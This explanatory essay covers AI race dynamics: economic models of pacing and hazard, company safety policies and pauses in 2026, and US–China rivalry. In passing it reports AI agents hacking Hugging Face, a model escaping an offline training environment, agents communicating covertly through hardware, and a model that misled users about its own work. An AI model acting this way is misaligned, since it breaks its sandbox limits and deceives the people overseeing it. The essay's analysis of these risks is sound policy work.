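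A disaster hurts both players equally in this model and in the one with the suicide region, so sharing the danger cannot explain why it fails to deter players in that region. The difference is that a firm here can reduce the danger by slowing down, and its rival can see this and respond. That seems closer to the current industry, in which companies release one AI system after another and watch what their competitors do. The suicide region better describes a company or state that is convinced a rival is about to deploy a decisive system and cannot be stopped.

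### Rivals who can't see each other's progress

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and rivals may not know how capable these models are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between a firm's progress and when its rival can see it. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead equal to (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

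In the middle region, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger. With the figures above, the paper's formula implies that lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens it by about 86%, although pacing remains better for both firms. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag. So secrecy does the most harm when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, could shorten the lag by tracking models before release.

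Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows that better information doesn't always help. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will want to stop too. If firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain eventually.

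Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. An inspection scheme that takes months to confirm a halt could therefore have a different effect from one that takes days.

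### How much faster a race would be

Gan tries to quantify the effect of competition by modeling three AI companies during a "takeoff", the period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies' computing power doubles every six months. Each company chooses what share of it to use for making AI more capable, while 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers.

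The hazard in any month is

λ = [*h* + *k* × speed] × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *h* is the danger from using AI at its current capability, which continues as long as people use it. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. This danger depends on how far capability advances, so spreading the same advance over more months does not change the total. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the assumed rate reduces all later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been.

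Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each advance, but also leaves people exposed to each level of capability for longer. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. Gan calls the reduction in *H* from one more month of delay the value of a month. A company accepts the delay only if this value is high enough, and how high depends on what the company takes into account:

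| What companies take into account | Value a month must have | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the prize, and a third of the hazard they add | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the hazard they add | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
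| One common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, the companies set the pace that is best for all three together. Delay hurts them only by postponing profits, a loss that Gan puts at 0.25% a month. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds (the hazard externality), so it will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces hazard by three times as much as under the common rule. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points to the required reduction, because arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning. In the model, a one-year lead multiplies its odds against any one rival by 2.5.

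How much of the danger comes from competition depends on whether one first ends the competition or first makes companies count all the hazard they add. If the companies stop competing for the prize but still ignore most of the hazard they add, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If they first count all the hazard, the chance falls to 33%, and ending the competition then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard needs only a third as large a gain to justify the same speed.

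Gan repeated the calculation with a lower chance of catastrophe in the race, 25%. Removing the contest then accounts for 69% of the improvement if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%. The hazard externality is therefore the larger cause on average.

These figures describe a scenario, and several are assumptions. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend 50% of their computing power on capability, the share assumed to produce that takeoff. The model therefore assumes that competition would produce an 18-month takeoff, and estimates how much longer the companies would take under a common rule. That estimate also depends on a guess about how productive safety research is.

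The method also fails if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe is below 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would make the companies go at least as fast as the scenario assumes, even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous. If the true figure for such a takeoff is below 12%, Gan's results do not support blaming the contest.

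### One company's restraint, common rules and open research

In Gan's scenario, if one of the three companies slows to the pace that the common rule would set, the other two choose to slow down somewhat, cutting the share of their computing power spent on capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the first company cuts its share only to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made the same cut.

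The others might not slow down at all. In the model, a small cut by one company makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's baseline falls exactly on the boundary between these two cases. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

Even a binding rule reduces the risk much less if it allows only a short delay. The best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. The limit on delay matters if a foreign rival is close behind, because the rule binds only the three companies.

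More surprisingly, companies in the model slow down to the same pace as under a common rule if they all publish their findings about capability immediately. None can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each company's research also advances all the others, so each has to take into account the full danger it creates.

In practice, this is a weak argument for releasing AI models openly. Gan points out that companies would publish late or keep some research private, which would restore some of the competition, and that foreign rivals would read the results too. The model also includes only the danger that AI escapes human control, not the danger that published findings could help people who want to use AI for an attack.

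Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from speeding up. It could still make the race less dangerous by increasing safety work. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would race harder, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. That is a slightly larger reduction than if one company almost stopped its capability research. But the accord doesn't require this increase, so these figures don't forecast its effect.

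### When delay adds danger

A pause stops the danger that comes from building stronger models. It doesn't remove the danger from models that people already use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a simple test for whether a short pause reduces the total danger. It does so if

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the amount of safety knowledge gained per month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. The test assumes that development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done without the pause.

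At the start of the 18-month takeoff, a month of research at the usual rate reduces later hazards by about 8%. The hazard still to come is 1.39 and standing still adds only 0.002 a month, so a month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002 ≈ 0.12. By month 17, under Gan's formulas, a month of delay would remove about 0.06 of later hazard but add about 0.18, making a catastrophe more likely. The existing AI is already dangerous by then, and less hazard remains for research to reduce.

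The turning point is at month 15.9 with the usual amount of safety research. If, during the pause, the company moves its capability computing power into safety, the turning point comes at month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, it comes at month 14.8. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause adds danger whenever it happens, because people are exposed to the same AI for longer and learn nothing in the meantime. In that case even Gan's common rule would not slow the companies down.

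Pausing later can work better than pausing immediately, because researchers may learn more from studying stronger models, and what they learn from weak ones may stop being useful. In Gan's scenario, if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of the early knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about month 9. Starting then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. If only one of these effects is present, waiting brings almost no benefit.

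The value of delay therefore depends mostly on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the hazard from each of three companies below about 1.6% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final AI would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

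In one plan, the companies spend the first year entirely on safety research. Then they develop AI at the original pace and use their remaining computing power for safety. Development takes only an eighth of their computing power because they now have four times as much of it. The plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level, and at 69% it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. But customers get no service for two and a half years, which few companies would accept unless forced to.

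*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delay also prolongs exposure to threats unrelated to existing AI, such as asteroid strikes, which a safe superintelligence might be able to prevent. This added risk is probably small compared with the danger in Gan's scenario. If we assume, for illustration, an invented 1% chance of catastrophe from other threats each year, the 51 extra months under the common rule would add about 4 percentage points of risk. The rule would cut the risk from the race by 69 points if that risk were 75%, and by 21 points if it were 25%.

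## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In theoretical models, competition could lead a company to take fewer precautions or move faster. The evidence from real companies in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training dangerous models, but OpenAI stopped training twice, and both companies held models back from release.

A company's pace alone doesn't show why it hurries or slows down. Competition may make a company hurry, but it may also be saving money or working carelessly. One that slows down may be cautious, short of computing power, worried about lawsuits, or so far ahead that it loses little by waiting.

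### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy that sets out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published its policy first, in September 2023. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

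Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as capable. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

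Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic became less careful in practice. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It turned some future obligations, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

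Anthropic also had reasons for the change besides competition, and cited the lack of agreement on federal rules. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thought it had been a mistake to make such specific commitments in the first place. A company without rivals could have reached the same conclusion. The promise had presumably also become harder to keep as Anthropic's models approached the point where it would apply.

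The other two companies had already made their policies depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

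Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the "critical" level for hacking ability. A company in that position might rewrite its rules to tighten them or to avoid being bound by them.

These clauses show that companies expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards. Showing that it has done so would require a case in which a company used its clause to lower a safeguard.

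### Late reports and resignations

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has rushed its tests, but they can see when it publishes a safety report late. In late March 2025, Google made available what it called an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published the model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and tests, about three weeks later. Google could have been hurrying to answer its rivals, or it could have given documentation a low priority.

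Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In his post, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said the two companies race for different reasons. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else will act responsibly, while many at OpenAI have not taken in how much is at stake.

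Only the account of Anthropic is about competition. It closely matches the case where several firms each think they are the most careful, which gives each an extra reason to stay in the race. The people Coxon describes at OpenAI could be just as careless in a company with no rivals.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, replied in a personal post. He agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, though he considered the risk from present models low. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This doesn't contradict Coxon, since a company can try its best and still be racing. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard reported. Either competition or ordinary cost-cutting could explain such underinvestment.

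David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, left the company some weeks after Coxon. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he described "perpetual sprints" and a habit of finding problems after release, which he said "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against any one mistake. Robinson saw the problem as cultural, because people who have succeeded through extreme confidence start from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

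Robinson's account is good evidence that OpenAI hurries, but weaker evidence that rivals make it hurry, because overconfidence would also explain most of what he saw. Competition could still contribute to this overconfidence if investors and customers favour companies that have few doubts. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, although they know far more than outsiders about how these companies make decisions.

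### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Many other training and testing jobs for Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. In ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

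The second pause began on September 20, after a model found a way out of a training environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI stopped frontier training until October 1 and had teams of its own AI agents look for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and a way for agents on separate machines to communicate through the hardware, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI's frontier training now uses stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recounts that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting AI data centres off from the internet was worth the burden for a company acting alone.

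The pauses refute the strongest form of the argument, that no company can stop unless its rivals stop too. They are less clear evidence of caution. The first followed an embarrassing public incident, and OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before it could resume the suspended work on Astra, as AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reported. A company might also pause to limit harm to its reputation or reduce the risk of lawsuits.

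A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity. A company short of capacity loses less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers. But a shortage can't explain the extra monitoring and the search for weaknesses, which also used computing power.

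The pauses were also short, lasting less than four weeks in total. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, although it had concluded that the model did reach the critical level. A company that is able to pause for a few weeks might still be unable to pause for the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

### Models held back from release

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing long tasks, but it did worse on alignment tests and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Holding back a nearly finished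 model gives rivals an opening, but an AI that deceives its users is also a bad product, so a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might have made the same decision. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a company would want to look responsible.

Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic was probably in a better position to pause than any rival. In the Armstrong model, when every team's capability is public, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, so restraint by a leader fits the theory of racing quite well. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence against the theory, because OpenAI had a rival ahead of it or close behind at the time.

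A pause in releases protects the public from misuse of new models, but it does not necessarily slow research. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If much of the danger comes from AI systems building their successors inside a company, a model can be dangerous before anyone outside has used it.

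Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. He said the company was also unsure how safe such a new technology was, which would have been a reason to wait even without concern about a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Mythos had found flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

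Some delays in 2026 were involuntary, so they are not evidence of restraint by the companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed employees across the industry. A week after OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, more than 1,100 people published *Pacing the Frontier*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

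Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

The signatories claimed that competition prevents companies from slowing down. Agreement among senior researchers at rival companies is stronger evidence for this than a complaint from one of them, because they know how their employers make decisions. But the claim also suits the companies, because it blames the whole industry for haste, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Signing did not reduce a company's sales or take up research time. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training on its own, so the pressure cannot have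 been as absolute as some signatories suggested.

### Amodei's two essays

In January, Amodei called AI a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, and said this made it very difficult to impose any restraint (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He conceded that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom" and make the risks worse.

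Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also suggested to him that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He had thought a slowdown made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, but he now thought there was a great deal to learn.

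Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

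Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one it could take without slowing down, and has since begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier to sustain, for the reason Fudenberg and Koh give.

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Only Altman made a new commitment, and it did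 not include slowing development.

Critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a possible market of $30 trillion. A common limit on speed would help preserve its lead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Warnings about the technology's power may also impress investors. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists marketing before the share sale as one of many readings of the essay.

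These interests explain why Anthropic might prefer a common limit, but they don't explain as well why its rivals supported one. A limit that froze the current ranking would hurt xAI and Google more than it helped them. Perhaps they hoped to catch up during a slowdown, or agreed with Amodei about the danger. Agreeing also committed them to little, because the proposal did not yet set a limit.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30 along with the pause in releases. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also admitted that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He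 wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but the company is not a neutral source on its own sacrifices.

In February, Anthropic argued that one careful developer's pause could make the world less safe. That argument fits poorly with its decision nine months later to stop releasing new advanced models without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Either competition had constrained it less than it said, or its position had improved enough for it to take the risk. Pausing releases is also a smaller sacrifice than the pause in training that its old policy required.

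### Competing on safety

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer, through a "race to the top" in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He does not use the term to mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Whenever a recruit chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Customers and journalists can sometimes have a similar effect.

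Safety policies offer some evidence that AI companies copy each other's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies similar to Anthropic's within a year of its first one, though they might have done so anyway. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had hoped other companies would copy it, but that only some of its hopes for the policy had come true. More recently, OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same day Anthropic did, though widespread public alarm after Coxon's resignation gave it other reasons to agree.

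Limits on internet access are probably not a third example, despite the order in which the companies announced them. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy on October 23, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. But the model that prompted OpenAI's second pause had already escaped from an offline environment on September 20, so OpenAI must have started this work before Anthropic introduced its limits.

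A company can gain from being safer only if recruits or customers can see the difference. They can see that it has published a policy or given evaluators access, but they can't easily see how many weeks it spent testing a model or which problems it left out of a report. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging this about Anthropic's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Competition could therefore improve visible precautions while eroding hidden ones.

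### Data that would separate the explanations

Public statements can't settle how much of this conduct competition caused. Company records could narrow it down:

| Conduct | Would point to competition | Would point to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker safety policies | The company lowers a safeguard soon after a rival releases a comparable model | It drops similar promises in areas where it has no close rival |
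| Hurried tests and late reports | Testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch | Testing is just as short when no launch is near |
| Pauses in training | Pauses end early when a rival pulls ahead | Their length depends on public attention or spare computing power |
| Models held back | The company holds models back only when it has a comfortable lead | It holds back only models that customers would have disliked anyway |
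| Safety measures copied from rivals | The company adopts them after losing recruits or customers over them | Its plans for them are older than the rival's announcement |

The most useful record would list, for every model, the planned launch date and tests, the tests completed, and the reason for any change. Companies do not control when their rivals launch, so researchers could compare testing on models that were nearly ready when a rival launched unexpectedly with testing on models that were not. If companies regularly cut testing after such surprises, competition would explain the cuts much better than culture or cost, which do not change overnight. Evaluators with an employee's access could collect these records, but Amodei does not mention launch schedules when he describes their job.

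## Whether the United States and China are racing, and what that does

The US government could order all American AI companies to slow down at once, but no authority can give the United States and China the same order. They can sign a treaty, but no court can make either of them keep it.

States also have more to fear from losing than companies do, and more ways to stop a rival. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but a state may worry that a stronger rival will dictate to it or attack it. Governments can keep military systems secret for years, while companies eventually have to sell their products, which lets competitors buy and test them. A state that can't keep up might sabotage its rival's data centres or start a war.

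### The security dilemma, step by step

With AI, the security dilemma could unfold like this:

1. An American company builds a model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software, and uses it to repair American systems.
2. Chinese officials know that the same model could help attack Chinese systems, and they can't check that nobody will use it that way.
3. They prepare for the worst by speeding up China's own AI projects and stealing what they can.
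4. American officials see the projects and the theft but not the fear behind them, and conclude that China wants to dominate.
5. They restrict China's access to chips and urge their own companies to hurry, which confirms what Chinese officials suspected.

Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic kept from general release in April, roughly fits the first two steps. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that for at least six months the United States had such a model and China did not. He thinks President Xi Jinping could reasonably expect an American attack before China finishes building up its forces. Ferguson also thinks news reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's role in the American war against Iran, but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway.

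A fairly small suspicion can keep the process going. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing does a state 20 units of harm whatever its rival intends, while holding back does it 100 units of harm if the rival is hostile and none if the rival is peaceful. The state does better by racing once it puts the chance of hostility above 20%. So two states could race even though each thinks the other is probably peaceful, and racing makes each look more hostile. Inspections could end the race if they brought each state's estimate below 20%, even if the two remained rivals.

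AI makes such suspicions hard to dispel. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, which existing tests measure badly. Two governments could therefore each expect to win the same war. Some analysts also fear that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving a country unable to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this. But a government that believed its weapons could be found, rightly or not, might be quicker to attack in a crisis.

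### Evidence that the two states are competing

The US government says it is racing. Its 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Members of both parties talk in similar terms, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this has led them to sacrifice regulation at home. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to create an "AI-first warfighting force".

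Export controls are stronger evidence of a race than speeches because they cost American companies sales. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, which is hard to explain unless Washington cares who is ahead. It tightened the controls again two days before President Trump landed in Shenzhen in November 2026 for talks with Xi. Companies now need licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, where Chinese firms might use them remotely. Firms headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. After the United States extended its controls in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths. Both sides then shelved these measures under a truce.

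China's industrial policy is ambitious too. In 2017, its government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The current five-year plan stresses self-reliance in science and technology. According to official figures in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), more than 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers use AI.

This evidence shows that the two countries are rivals, but not necessarily that they are racing to build superintelligence. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, distinguishes five contests: developing AGI, using AI throughout the economy, dominating the world market for it, gaining military power from it, and managing its risks. American officials who talk about winning don't all mean building AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent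 AGI "a distraction", while David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Competing to sell chips and software gives a government much less reason to risk losing control of AI than racing to build AGI does.

### The gap between the models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in hacking and related skills. Neither estimate covers unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems could be larger or smaller.

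Part of the dispute is about how China got so close to the United States in AI. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026) reports that in early September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the method. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

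The effect of an American pause depends on how much Chinese companies rely on copying American models. If they rely mainly on copying, a pause would soon slow them too, and copying alone would be unlikely to let them overtake. If they could keep up their pace without copying, a one-year pause could erase the entire American lead. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, far more than the measured gap in public models.

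### Whether China is in the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning that talk of a race could itself be dangerous, considers the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him arguing that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many people who promote the story about China benefit from it.

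An article in *Transformer* by one of his co-authors gives examples. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the plans for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every policy it wanted. The companies' interests are a reason to distrust their account of China, but they don't show that it is false.

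Chinese policy is better evidence. The AI Plus initiative, the country's main AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI applications through industry. The five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. According to an introduction to his *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng contrasts this practical approach with an almost religious American quest for superintelligence. But he also wants Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, which is still a race, though not one to build superintelligence.

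The case that China isn't racing to build AGI has two gaps. First, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it, and a government can end up in a race because its companies are in one. Second, China's restraint may also reflect a shortage of chips. A country short of chips has good reason to prefer applications to a huge investment in computing power, and it might change course if it got more.

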